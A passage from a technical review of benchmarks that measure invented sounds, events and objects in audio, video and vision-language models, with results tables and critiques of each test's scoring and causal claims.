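The gap between describing recordings and answering questions about them suggests that the language backbone often receives information that it does not use. Kuan and Lee tested a remedy based on this idea by asking each model to describe the recording before answering. The share of absent sounds that Qwen2-Audio correctly denied rose from 12% to 58%. The audio was the same both times, so poor audio perception alone does not explain the earlier errors. However, the share of present sounds that it wrongly denied also rose, from about 1% to about 24%, so part of the gain came from answering "no" more often.

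### HalluAudio: speech, sound and music

*HalluAudio*, released in April 2026, covers more kinds of audio. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, give its size as 5,720 questions, although their figures for the individual tasks add up to 5,917. Three specialists in speech and audio checked the questions and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91). The test has three parts:

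- *Speech:* which word comes first, how often a word occurs, whether two speakers overlap, which phrase is louder or faster, and whether an altered transcript still matches the recording.
- *Environmental sound:* whether a sound is present, whether two sounds occur together or overlap, which comes first and which is louder.
- *Music:* genre, instrument, order, loudness and the number of different sounds, partly using recordings of the mridangam, a South Indian drum.

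Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hallucination. In *fabrication*, the model reports a sound that did not occur. In *contradiction*, its answer conflicts with the recording, for instance by reversing the order of two sounds. In *unjustified affirmation*, it answers "yes" without enough evidence. Their definition excludes errors caused by difficult reasoning or ambiguous recordings. But their main score is accuracy, which also falls when a model misses a sound, miscounts or refuses to answer.

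They tested 14 models, though not all of them on every part. The table shows accuracy for the nine tested on the environmental sound part. The first two columns give accuracy on individual tasks in that part, and the others are averages over tasks.

| Model | Present sounds | Absent sounds | All speech tasks | All sound tasks | All music tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88% | 98% | not tested | 85% | 51% |
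| MiMo-Audio | 72% | 95% | 53% | 83% | 76% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27% | 84% | not tested | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 78% | 17% | 39% | 32% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 99% | 63% | 38% | 73% | 58% |
| Pengi | 34% | 46% | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 95% | 40% | 46% | 71% | 58% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98% | 11% | 29% | 67% | 28% |
| Kimi-Audio | 94% | 6% | 41% | 39% | 45% |

Qwen2-Audio averages slightly higher than Audio Flamingo 3 on the sound tasks, but fails on 89% of the absent sounds, compared with 16% for Audio Flamingo 3. An average over such different tasks is therefore a poor measure of hallucination. Gemini's figures are also hard to interpret because it often refused to answer, once replying that it had no access to audio files.

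When Zhao and colleagues rephrased 1,000 questions, the accuracy of five models changed by only 0.7 percentage points on average. But the same model can score very differently on different tests. Sun, Zhou and colleagues asked about absent sounds in four collections of recordings, choosing sounds that were not among a clip's labels. Kimi-Audio answered correctly 41% to 65% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 43% to 78%, far above their scores on HalluAudio. Audio Flamingo 3 ranged from 70% to 95%.

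The widest gap was on recordings from UnAV-100, a set of long video clips, where Audio Flamingo 3 correctly identified 92% of the absent sounds as absent and Kimi-Audio 41%. Kimi-Audio also recognised only 50% of the present sounds in these recordings, so a tendency to answer "yes" does not explain its result. A fourth model, TimeAudio, could not be compared properly because it tended to give start and end times for sounds that never occurred instead of answering whether they were present.

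Sun, Zhou and colleagues then trained Audio Flamingo 3 on questions about both present and absent sounds. They adjusted the language model with LoRA and kept the audio encoder frozen. On one of the four collections, Clotho-Moment, accuracy rose from 70% to 88% on absent sounds and from 66% to 85% on present sounds, so the model had not simply learned to say "no". Since the encoder did not change, its output must already have contained much of the information needed. The team also inserted written timestamps among the audio vectors and trained on other recordings from Clotho-Moment, so the gains may not come entirely from the questions about absent sounds.

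### Checking whether the recording supports a word

These tests count errors but don't show what in the recording, if anything, prompted them. Sun, Lv and colleagues tried to find out by examining a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on each part of the input. In 495 descriptions by Audio Flamingo 3, the model's total attention to the audio was about the same for invented sounds as for real ones, contrary to an existing explanation that models invent sounds when they pay too little attention to the audio. The moments the model attended to could still differ.

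Their method therefore checks what the model represents at those moments:

1. The model describes a recording, and its own language model picks out the sounds named in the description.
2. For each sound, the method finds the three audio positions that received the most attention in each of several middle layers.
3. It compares the model's internal vector at each position with vectors that the same language model produces for written captions, and retrieves the closest captions.
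4. A position casts one vote for the sound if any of these captions mentions a matching sound.

The support for a sound e is the total number of votes,

S(e) = Σₗ Σᵢ vₗᵢ,

where vₗᵢ is 1 if position i in layer l supports the sound and 0 otherwise. For Audio Flamingo 3, the method uses eight layers, so the maximum is 24 votes. On AudioSet Strong, a set of recordings with detailed labels, it flags a sound as invented if it gets fewer than five.

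In one example, the model described flowing water and a bleating goat. The captions retrieved for the water mentioned water, but those for the goat suggested something else. To check the retrieval itself, the team compared real recordings with silence. At 64% of the positions in real recordings, at least one of the five closest captions matched the clip's label, compared with 3% for silence.

To reduce hallucination, the method silences the moments in the recording linked to the flagged sounds, keeps those linked to the supported ones, and has the model describe the recording again. The table compares the method's detection with the best of three alternatives, which use the model's uncertainty or its total attention to the audio. ECHO-I and coverage measure the effect of silencing.

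| Recordings and model | Detection F1 | Best alternative | ECHO-I, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet Strong, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 22.7% → 14.9% | 31.8% → 34.1% |
| AudioSet Strong, Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.61 | 0.51 | 30.5% → 21.4% | 35.5% → 38.6% |
| AudioSet Strong, Step-Audio 2 mini | 0.54 | 0.46 | 19.7% → 19.4% | 30.5% → 27.8% |
| DCASE 2019, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 2.9% → 2.2% | 60.1% → 60.3% |
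| DCASE 2019, Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.50 | 0.34 | 7.9% → 6.5% | 59.7% → 54.7% |
| DCASE 2019, Step-Audio 2 mini | 0.54 | 0.48 | 7.3% → 6.4% | 60.5% → 58.3% |

The labels in DCASE 2019, a set of household recordings, cover only ten kinds of sound, and the scoring excludes everything else. The low rates on this set therefore do not mean that the models are reliable there.

The detection scores may also be too favourable. According to an appendix, the team selected the test clips after inspecting outcomes. Audio Flamingo 3 invented a sound in 51% of its descriptions in the detection test but in only 34% in the mitigation test, before any silencing. Both tests used 500 clips from AudioSet Strong and the same matching rule, and two random samples of that size would rarely differ so much.

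The study gives mixed evidence about where the errors start. The method caught about two thirds of the sounds that Audio Flamingo 3 invented on AudioSet Strong. In those cases, the internal audio vectors did not resemble the invented sound, which suggests that the wrong word arose later, in the language backbone. In the remaining third, the vectors resembled the sound closely enough to pass. The encoder may have confused one sound with another, or the sound may have been real but unlabelled. Both inferences are uncertain because the vectors come from the middle of the backbone, which has already processed the encoder's output by that point.

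Silencing selected moments also removed many inventions, which suggests that the models did not produce them from text alone. But silencing random moments increased inventions, raising ECHO-I from 22.7% to 26.7% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 19.7% to 35.2% for Step-Audio 2 mini. The models may fill gaps with plausible sounds, or the abrupt cuts may resemble real sounds.

### Sounds inferred from a picture

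A model that takes in both pictures and sound can make another kind of mistake. For example, it may report barking when shown a silent dog. The picture encoder has recognised the dog correctly, and the audio encoder may have made no error either.

Nishimura and colleagues looked for such errors in Video-LLaMA, an early model of this type. They showed it 1,000 videos, asked "What do you hear?" and checked the answers by hand. They found hallucinations in 323 answers (the paper's abstract says 332) and sorted them into three types. In some, the model got both the source of the sound and the action wrong. In others, it got only the action wrong, as when it said a woman in the video was playing a harp but she was not. Most often, it got only the source wrong, as when it reported a trumpet instead of a tuba.

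The researchers assume that Video-LLaMA neglected the sound and relied on the picture. That is plausible for the harp, but a model could confuse a trumpet with a tuba from either the sound or the picture. In another example, the model reported a crying baby when no baby appeared in the video, so the picture does not directly explain the error. Separating these causes would have required muting the videos or hiding the pictures, which the researchers did not do.

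They trained a classifier to detect the hallucinations from the sound and the written answer, without the picture. It reached an F1 of 88%, compared with 40% for random guessing. The soundtrack may have contained enough information to detect most of the errors. But the classifier could also have learned which answers tend to be wrong, such as those naming common instruments, and they had no text-only version to rule this out.

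### Recordings with nothing to hear

Removing the sound is the most direct way to find out what a model contributes by itself. Kuan and Lee replaced their recordings with silence and found that the models still hallucinated severely. One model, asked to describe the silence, reported a car door closing nearby. Kuan and Lee give no rates, so readers cannot compare the models or tell how much of their ordinary error would remain without sound.

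To reduce hallucination, Hsu and colleagues subtracted a model's word scores for a silent recording from its scores for the real one. Qwen2-Audio's share of "yes" answers fell from 83% to 60%. Much of its tendency to say "yes" therefore does not depend on the sound in the recording.

Zhao and colleagues ran no silent or text-only version of HalluAudio, but one of its speech tasks is similar. It pairs a recording of only noise with the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?", which falsely presupposes that someone speaks. Ten of the 11 models scored below 9%. LLaMA-Omni2 scored almost 100%, but its published sample answer is that it has no access to the recording, so it may have refused without using the audio. The scoring is also inconsistent. The paper counts Pengi's answer, "static", as an error but accepts "There is white noise" from Step-Audio 2 mini.

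Zhao and colleagues attribute the invented speech to language priors. The fluent wording fits that explanation, but it does not show that the priors came from text-only training. Qwen2-Audio, for example, answered "Kids are talking by the door," one of the two sentences that actors speak in RAVDESS, a widely used collection of emotional speech. The model therefore probably learned the sentence from audio data. MiMo-Audio's "Thank you for watching!" could likewise come from the transcripts of online videos.

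For the reverse control, Kuan and Lee used a separate captioning system to describe each recording, then had LLaMA 3.1, a text-only model, answer the questions from the captions alone. It answered "yes" 12.5% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% for the Qwen and SALMONN models, and it wrongly reported about 2% of the absent sounds as present. It also missed roughly four fifths of the present sounds, presumably because the short captions left them out.

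The result shows that a text-trained language model does not necessarily output "yes" when the evidence is missing, but audio training may not be what created this tendency in the other models. Their backbones are different language models, and a caption is a different kind of input from audio. A closer comparison would give the same captions to the original text-only backbone of each audio model.

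## How are invented events measured in models that watch video?

Like an image model, a video model can name an object that isn't in the video. It can also describe an action that nobody performed, reverse the order of two real events, or give an event the wrong cause. Most tests for these errors either use questions about one event at a time, as POPE does for objects, or compare the model's description with a list of the events in the video.

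Video also adds a source of error that photographs don't have, because most models receive a limited number of still frames rather than the full recording (Video-LLaVA takes eight). An event can fall between those frames, so a model that invents an event in a long video may not have received the frames that contradict it. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) used 2,522 questions about 227 long videos. The median video lasted 26 minutes, and the median stretch needed to answer a question lasted ten seconds. If a model takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a 26-minute video, they are 49 seconds apart, and about four times in five none of them will show a ten-second event. When Gong and colleagues gave three systems only the relevant seconds, accuracy rose from 27–35% to 47–49%.

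### Pairs of questions

Many models tend to answer "yes". *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by pairing questions. The basic question is about something in the video, and the hallucinated question is about something that is not. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly.

One pair of questions in *VideoHallucer* is about a video on making beef tacos. The basic question is whether to drain off the fat and move the meat to a bowl. The hallucinated question is whether to fill the shells and top them with sour cream, cheese and lettuce, which is a normal step in making tacos but is not in this video.

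The test has 1,800 questions about 948 videos. The first three rows below show what fixed strategies would score, and the "average" column is calculated from the two before it.

| | Basic | Hallucinated | Average | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1% | 20.3% | 57.7% | 17.8% |
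| PLLaVA-34B | 90.8% | 50.8% | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 53.3% |
| People | 90.0% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 85.0% |

Video-LLaVA's average score is better than random guessing, but its paired score is worse because it answers "yes" to about four in five of the hallucinated questions.

Like F1 in POPE, the paired score counts omissions as well as inventions, so it includes the quarter of basic questions that GPT-4o missed. The hallucinated column comes closer to measuring invention alone, but it means little without the basic column.

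### Misleading questions and rare events

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, tried to separate two kinds of expectation. In their account, the language backbone learns from text which events are common, such as a person drinking coffee. Training on captioned images then teaches the model to connect objects with events, so that a person and a bicycle suggest riding. Their 400 videos, most of them short, fall into two groups:

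- *Misleading questions:* The video shows an everyday event, and the question names a different one involving the same objects. This group is meant to test the language prior.
- *Rare events:* The video shows something unusual, such as people standing in the traffic lane while a car drives over the crosswalk. The model has to say whether the usual event happened, or describe the video. This group is meant to test associations learned from images and text together.

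The table shows accuracy for seven of the 11 models. The rare-event columns cover videos that are unusual throughout, and leave out those that mix rare and common events.

| Model | Misleading questions | Rare events, yes or no | Rare events, description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 61% | 50% |
| VILA | 83% | 54% | 20% |
| PLLaVA | 81% | 46% | 17% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 72% | 49% | 9% |
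| Video-LLaVA | 41% | 31% | 8% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 7% | 11% | 0% |

Two of the models recognised the objects in these videos about as well as people did, so they often identified the person and the bicycle and still got the event wrong.

The two groups do not cleanly separate the sources. In both, the yes-or-no question names a common event that did not happen, and the wording may prompt a "yes". ShareGPT4Video's scores suggest a general tendency to say "yes", but PLLaVA rejected 81% of the misleading events and only 46% of the usual events in unusual scenes, so the scene evidently affected its answers. It could have learned the association between scene and event from either source, because texts about people and bicycles also mostly mention riding. Asking for a description avoids the leading question, but a description that leaves out the rare event also counts as wrong.

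### Scores in 2026

Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VADER*, ran three open models on both tests:

| Model | VideoHallucer, all pairs | Additions that are true in general | Other additions | EventHallusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.9% | 61.5% | 94.5% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 51.4% | 16.5% | 52.5% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.4% | 15.0% | 51.5% | 60.2% |

The two middle columns are VideoHallucer's categories for claims that go beyond the video. The taco question is in the first category because its claim is correct as general knowledge. All three models did much worse on this category than on the second. Videos in both categories average 187 seconds, so missing frames are unlikely to explain the gap. The models seem to affirm a step because it is usual, whether or not the video shows it.

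Qwen3-VL-8B's lead on VideoHallucer may partly reflect a difference in scoring. The other two models' category scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, as 200 pairs per category would produce, but Qwen3-VL-8B's are not.

EventHallusion scores also depend on which kinds of response a team counts. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined yes-or-no answers with descriptions and reported 32.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues had reported 64.8% for the same model on the yes-or-no questions alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest combined score, 49.2%, before any method for reducing hallucinations was applied.

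### NOAH: does a coherent story create false events?

Models may also invent events to make a video hang together. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, call this tendency a narrative prior. To test for it, they interrupted videos with clips that did not belong:

1. They chose 1,000 videos with at least four separate events from ActivityNet-Captions, a collection with descriptions of each event.
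2. For each video, they ranked clips from other videos by how similar their CLIP vectors were to its own, and took the most similar, the median and the least similar.
3. They inserted each clip at the start, middle or end, which made nine versions of every video and 9,000 in all.

The inserted clip was between an eighth and a half as long as the original video, so that frame sampling would not skip it. Models then described the composite videos, and GPT-4o compared the events in each description with the annotated ones. Two measures apply to whole captions:

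CHR = captions with at least one invented event / all captions

COR = captions that omit at least one event / all captions

The other three are rates that Lee and colleagues compute for each caption and then average:

EHR = invented events / all events in the caption

EOR = omitted original events / all original events

IEOR = omitted inserted events / all inserted events

If a caption reports five events and two did not happen, its EHR is 40%. An event with the wrong person, object or action counts as invented, but a wrong colour usually does not.

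NOAH also includes yes-or-no questions about whether the inserted event is present, where it comes in the order of events, and whether a false event that fits the story took place. The last column below gives accuracy on the 306 false events, each paired with a real one. A model gets credit only if it answers consistently.

| Model | Frames | CHR | EHR | EOR | IEOR | Story questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
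| BLIP-3-Video | 8 | 89% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 14% |
| Video-LLaVA | 8 | 77% | 52% | 78% | 86% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 8 | 82% | 51% | 71% | 83% | 28% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 8 | 71% | 28% | 48% | 44% | 39% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 16 | 80% | 33% | 53% | 52% | 21% |
| Video-LLaMA3-7B | 128 | 75% | 27% | 42% | 47% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 128 | 67% | 22% | 37% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 128 | 71% | 25% | 39% | 34% | 80% |
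| GPT-4o | 128 | 49% | 14% | 26% | 40% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 44% | 10% | 15% | 19% | 67% |

COR was above 83% for every open model, so almost every caption left something out. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better than the 7-billion one at rejecting false events when asked about them, but it invented slightly more events in its captions. GPT-4o answered only 15% of the questions about the order of events correctly.

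The choice of judge can change which of two closely matched models scores better. When Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced GPT-4o as judge, most rates fell and the overall ranking changed little. But each judge found fewer faulty captions from the other company's model than from its own company's. With GPT-4o as judge, CHR was 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 49% for GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, it was 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% for GPT-4o.

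The models might invent just as much about an uninterrupted video, so these figures alone do not show that stories cause the errors. Lee and colleagues checked this by giving three models eight frames from the original video, and then the same eight plus one from the inserted clip. EHR rose from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. So most of the invention occurred even without the inserted clip. The small increase might itself have another cause, since a single frame of an unfamiliar event is easy to misdescribe.

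Models also omitted the inserted event more often when describing the composite than when describing the clip alone. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the omission rate (IEOR) rose from 68% to 83%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the story, but the models saw eight frames of the clip alone and only one in the composite. They could have omitted the event because they had less visual information about it. Omissions of the original events fell for two of the three models.

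The better evidence for a narrative effect is that errors depended on the inserted clip's content and position. LLaVA-OneVision made more errors when the clip resembled the rest of the video, and Video-LLaVA made more when the clip came at the end. However, the number of frames had a larger effect than the insertion. mPLUG-Owl3's EHR fell from 37% to 22% when it was given 64 frames instead of eight, with the same language backbone.

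### VERHallu: the same question with a different video

In *VERHallu*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested relations between events: what caused what, what came next, and what happened as part of something larger. They cut 574 clips from about 25 hours of *Mr. Bean*, a comedy whose main character does ordinary things in odd ways, so that the usual expectation would often be wrong. A question might be why he puts meat into a vase.

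Each question has seven possible answers. One is correct, two are wrong but plausible from the question alone, and two are wrong but plausible from the question and the video together. The last two let the model decline to answer, one because the video does not contain enough information and the other because the model cannot understand the video.

For the control, the team asked the same 967 questions about clips in which the event does not occur. Each question then assumes something false, so the model should answer that it is unable to judge. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

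| Model | Original video: cause | Original video: what came next | Original video: part of an event | Swapped video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 36% | 43% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29% | 29% | 35% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41% | 51% | 41% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 55% | 40% | 45% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 16% | 21% | 19% | 32% |
| InternVL3-8B | 35% | 43% | 36% | 16% |
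| Video-LLaVA | 12% | 14% | 11% | 3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 15% | 15% | 12% | 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest commercial model in the comparison, was the best at explaining causes in the original videos. But it answered more than half of the questions about events missing from the swapped videos, when it should have declined. Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored well below chance because they almost never declined. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o come from samples of 200 questions of each type.

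A model can score high on the swapped videos without checking them. VideoLLaMA3-7B often declined even when it had the right video, which raises its score on the swapped videos but lowers it on the original ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B may follow the same pattern, since it scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter version on the swapped videos and lower on the originals. A better measure would subtract how often a model declines with the right video from how often it declines with the wrong one.

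With the original videos, the models chose wrong answers that fit both the question and the video more often than wrong answers that fit only the question. This counts against the explanation that the errors come from the text alone. The video influenced many of the wrong answers, but the models made incorrect inferences from it.

In a third task, models had to say whether one event caused, preceded or contained another, or whether there was no such relation. Always answering "none" would have scored 82% on the questions about causes, but 13 of the 14 open models scored below 27%. They asserted a causal link between almost any two events, which looks more like a bias toward that answer than knowledge about particular events.

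### What a changed video can establish

If a model gives the same answer after the video is replaced with a completely different one, the answer probably came from the question. VERHallu does not measure this directly, because it records whether the model declined to answer, not whether it repeated its earlier answer. A wrong answer could be a new one prompted by the new clip.

The answer could also stay the same because the model did not detect the change. *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) is based on the observation that visual encoders often fail to distinguish videos that look different but have similar meanings. This matters more for closely matched clips than for unrelated ones. *No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses generated clips that have the same background but show different events. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% on the yes-or-no questions about these pairs,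 and people scored 74%.

The backbone can also give little attention to most of a video, for reasons unrelated to what it learned about events. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, found that Video-LLaVA's attention concentrated on the first frame and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's on the seventh, even when they replaced that frame with a black one. Hiding the dominant frame from LLaVA-NeXT-Video's backbone raised its VideoHallucer score only from 27.1% to 29.3%, so this bias explains at most a small part of its errors.

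A blank video contains nothing for the encoder to misidentify. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) gave models blank videos and counted declining to answer as the correct response. Most models instead described the usual steps of a procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 9.3% of the time when the video lasted 10 seconds and 1.0% when it lasted 45 seconds. GPT-5-nano declined about 56% of the time regardless of length.

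As with images, such answers point to text-only training only if the backbone stayed frozen. Otherwise the model may have learned to give them from video captions, which also describe people filling taco shells.

Text alone can teach a model a good deal about what happens in videos. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), language models never trained on visual data correctly answered about 39% to 45% of the questions in common video tests. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, got 45.0% on VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, without the videos, while Video-LLaVA got 39.9% with them. It is therefore plausible that video models inherit invented events from text, but these scores measure only correct answers, and nobody checked whether the text models' mistakes matched the events that video models invent.

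A model that can answer a question without the video may still use the video when it has one. For 483 of the 661 questions in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026), at least one of ten models answered correctly without the video. On the other 178, the models' accuracy with the video ranged from 75% to 97%.

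## Do models name absent objects because the text makes them likely?

A model might report a knife in a photograph of a kitchen that has none. If a language prior caused this error, the encoder's output should not suggest a knife, and the model should favour reporting one even without the photograph. The error should also become more common when the question or the scene makes a knife more likely. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly by changing the question or the picture and comparing the answers. Their results show that the wording of a question can make a model describe an absent object. The evidence that associations learned from text do the same is weaker.

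### The case for the language prior

*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) makes the most direct case that object hallucinations come mainly from the language backbone's priors. The evidence is two experiments on LLaVA-1.5, using POPE's random questions about COCO images.

One experiment tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, CLIP, on its own. CLIP can turn both text and images into vectors, so the researchers took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, converted each into a phrase such as "A photo of a chair", and measured how similar the phrase's vector was to the image's. They counted the object as present if the similarity was high enough. CLIP was right on 83.01% of these questions, which suggests that the encoder captured the information needed to answer correctly and that the errors arose later in LLaVA-1.5.

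The other experiment removed the image. Let p_m be the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gives to the possible next tokens when it has both image and question, and p_u the probabilities when it has only the question. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p_m ‖ p_u) = Σ_y p_m(y) log [p_m(y) / p_u(y)],

is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly, so the wrong answers were closer to what the model would have said without the image. In one example, the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 saw Snow White with six dwarfs and gave their number as seven, with or without the picture.

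Ren and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a decoding rule that subtracts the text-only scores as the model generates text. The rule improved accuracy on POPE, but the results of both experiments have simpler explanations.

### Most of LLaVA-1.5's errors were omissions

The 83% looks impressive only if the questions were evenly split between present and absent objects. Ren and colleagues do not give the split, but it follows from the other scores they report for CLIP, a precision of 83.71% and a recall of 98.33%. If p is the share of questions about objects that were present, then

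true positives = 0.9833p

false negatives = 0.0167p

false positives = 0.9833p × (1/0.8371 − 1) ≈ 0.191p

accuracy = 1 − 0.0167p − 0.191p = 0.8301

and p is about 0.82. The full breakdown, as a share of all the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, is:

| | Object present | Object absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP counts it as present | 80.3% | 15.6% | 95.9% |
| CLIP counts it as absent | 1.4% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
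| Total | 81.7% | 18.3% | 100% |

LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores confirm the split. The 7-billion-parameter version had a precision of 92.13% and a recall of 72.80% on 3,000 questions, which means it missed about 408 present objects and reported about 93 absent ones. Omissions therefore made up 81% of its errors.

A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have scored about 82% on these questions, almost as much as CLIP. CLIP answered "yes" to 96% of them. On the questions about absent objects, which are the ones where LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated, CLIP gave the same wrong answer about 85% of the time. Taken at face value, this suggests that the hallucinations come from the encoder rather than the backbone.

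This result may be misleading, though, because it depends on how similar an object and image must be for the object to count as "present". Ren and colleagues describe the procedure but don't give this threshold. If it were low, CLIP would count almost every object as present, including absent ones that it scored lower than the real ones. To judge the encoder, readers would need CLIP's results at several thresholds, for present and absent objects separately, including on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got right.

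InstructBLIP would have been a better subject, because its scores in the same paper imply that nearly half of its errors were hallucinations. It answered yes for about 267 of the 1,500 randomly chosen absent objects and missed about 312 present ones. At the other extreme, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for only about 8 absent objects and missed about 481 present ones.

### Why wrong answers resemble answers without the image

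Most of the errors in the KL comparison are also omissions. About 81% of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers were "no", compared with 56% of its correct ones. If the model had a strong tendency to answer "no" without an image, its omissions would resemble its text-only answers, and this alone could produce much of the gap.

The text-only scores are evidence against this. Without the image, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 47.6% of the time, and its precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" to about 48% of the questions, so it had no strong default either way. The 13-billion-parameter version answered "yes" to only about 33%, but the KL figures come from the smaller version.

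Uncertainty is a better alternative explanation. Suppose the model without the image gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. If the image makes it 95% sure of the right answer, the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.49. If the image leaves it only 60% sure, the divergence is 0.02. The model is also more likely to be wrong in the second case, especially since Ren and colleagues sampled its answers. An answer with a 40% probability therefore came up 40% of the time. Wrong answers would then lie closer to the text-only ones even though the text favoured neither answer. A blurred object or a weak encoder could cause this uncertainty.

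In an appendix, the team defines hallucination as an answer that is nearly independent of the image and shows that the average KL divergence measures this dependence. The mathematics requires p_u to be the average of the model's outputs over all images, which may differ from its output without an image. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. A model can answer correctly without using the image, or use the image and mistake a helmet for a cap.

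Other data confirm that the measure is a rough guide. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) correlated a similar comparison of outputs with whether the answer was correct, using two models and two tests designed to expose language priors. In their paper, *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.56. Comparing the models' internal vectors with and without the image predicted correctness better. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one of the tests, the correlation was about 0.72, compared with 0.30 for the outputs. However, a model that is more certain of what it sees would also score higher on the internal measure.

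The comparison is also harder to interpret for longer texts, because at each step the text-only run receives the words that the model has already written with access to the image. Over 13 successive tokens of LLaVA-1.5's answers to open questions, the KL divergence between the two runs fell from 1.36 to 0.42. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that absent objects tend to appear later in descriptions, but the earlier words could also explain the fall. After "a man in a baseball uniform is swinging", the model can predict "a bat" without the image or a strong language bias.

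To show that text makes absent objects likely, researchers would need to compare the two models' answers question by question. They would check whether the text-only model favoured "yes" more often for the 93 or so absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 affirmed than for those it correctly denied. Ideally the text-only model would be the original Vicuna, since LLaVA-1.5's backbone was also trained on image data.

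### HalluScope: plausible objects and leading questions

Like InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 makes more errors on POPE about absent objects that fit the scene than about those that don't. Its false-positive rate, calculated from the results in *NoLan*, was about 6% for random objects, 9% for popular ones and 15% for adversarial ones.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, extended POPE's approach in April 2026 with a test called HalluScope. For each image they chose a present object, a random absent object and a plausible absent object, and wrote four questions. In a baseball scene, the questions were about:

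- a baseball bat, which was present
- a statue, which was absent and unrelated to the scene
- a baseball cap, which was absent but plausible
- the logo on the batter's baseball cap, which falsely presupposes that there is one.

To find the plausible object, the team measured how often pairs of objects appear together in images, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

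P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. PMI is zero if the two objects appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. For each candidate, the team added up its positive PMI values with all the objects in the scene, then chose the absent candidate with the highest total.

HalluScope has two sets of 3,000 images each. One takes its candidate objects from COCO's labels and the other from an object detector, Florence-2. The table shows results for the COCO set. The first four columns of figures show how often answers were correct. For the false presupposition, a correct answer is one that rejects it. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

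| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False presupposition | Denied the object, then described it (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% | 48.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% | 32.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% | 16.7% |
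| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% | 27.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for 9% of the random absent objects and 45% of the plausible ones. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain so large a gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, answered "yes" for 3% and 19%. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' visual perception is good enough and that the errors come from learned associations and, above all, the wording of the question.

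### Plausible objects are also harder to see

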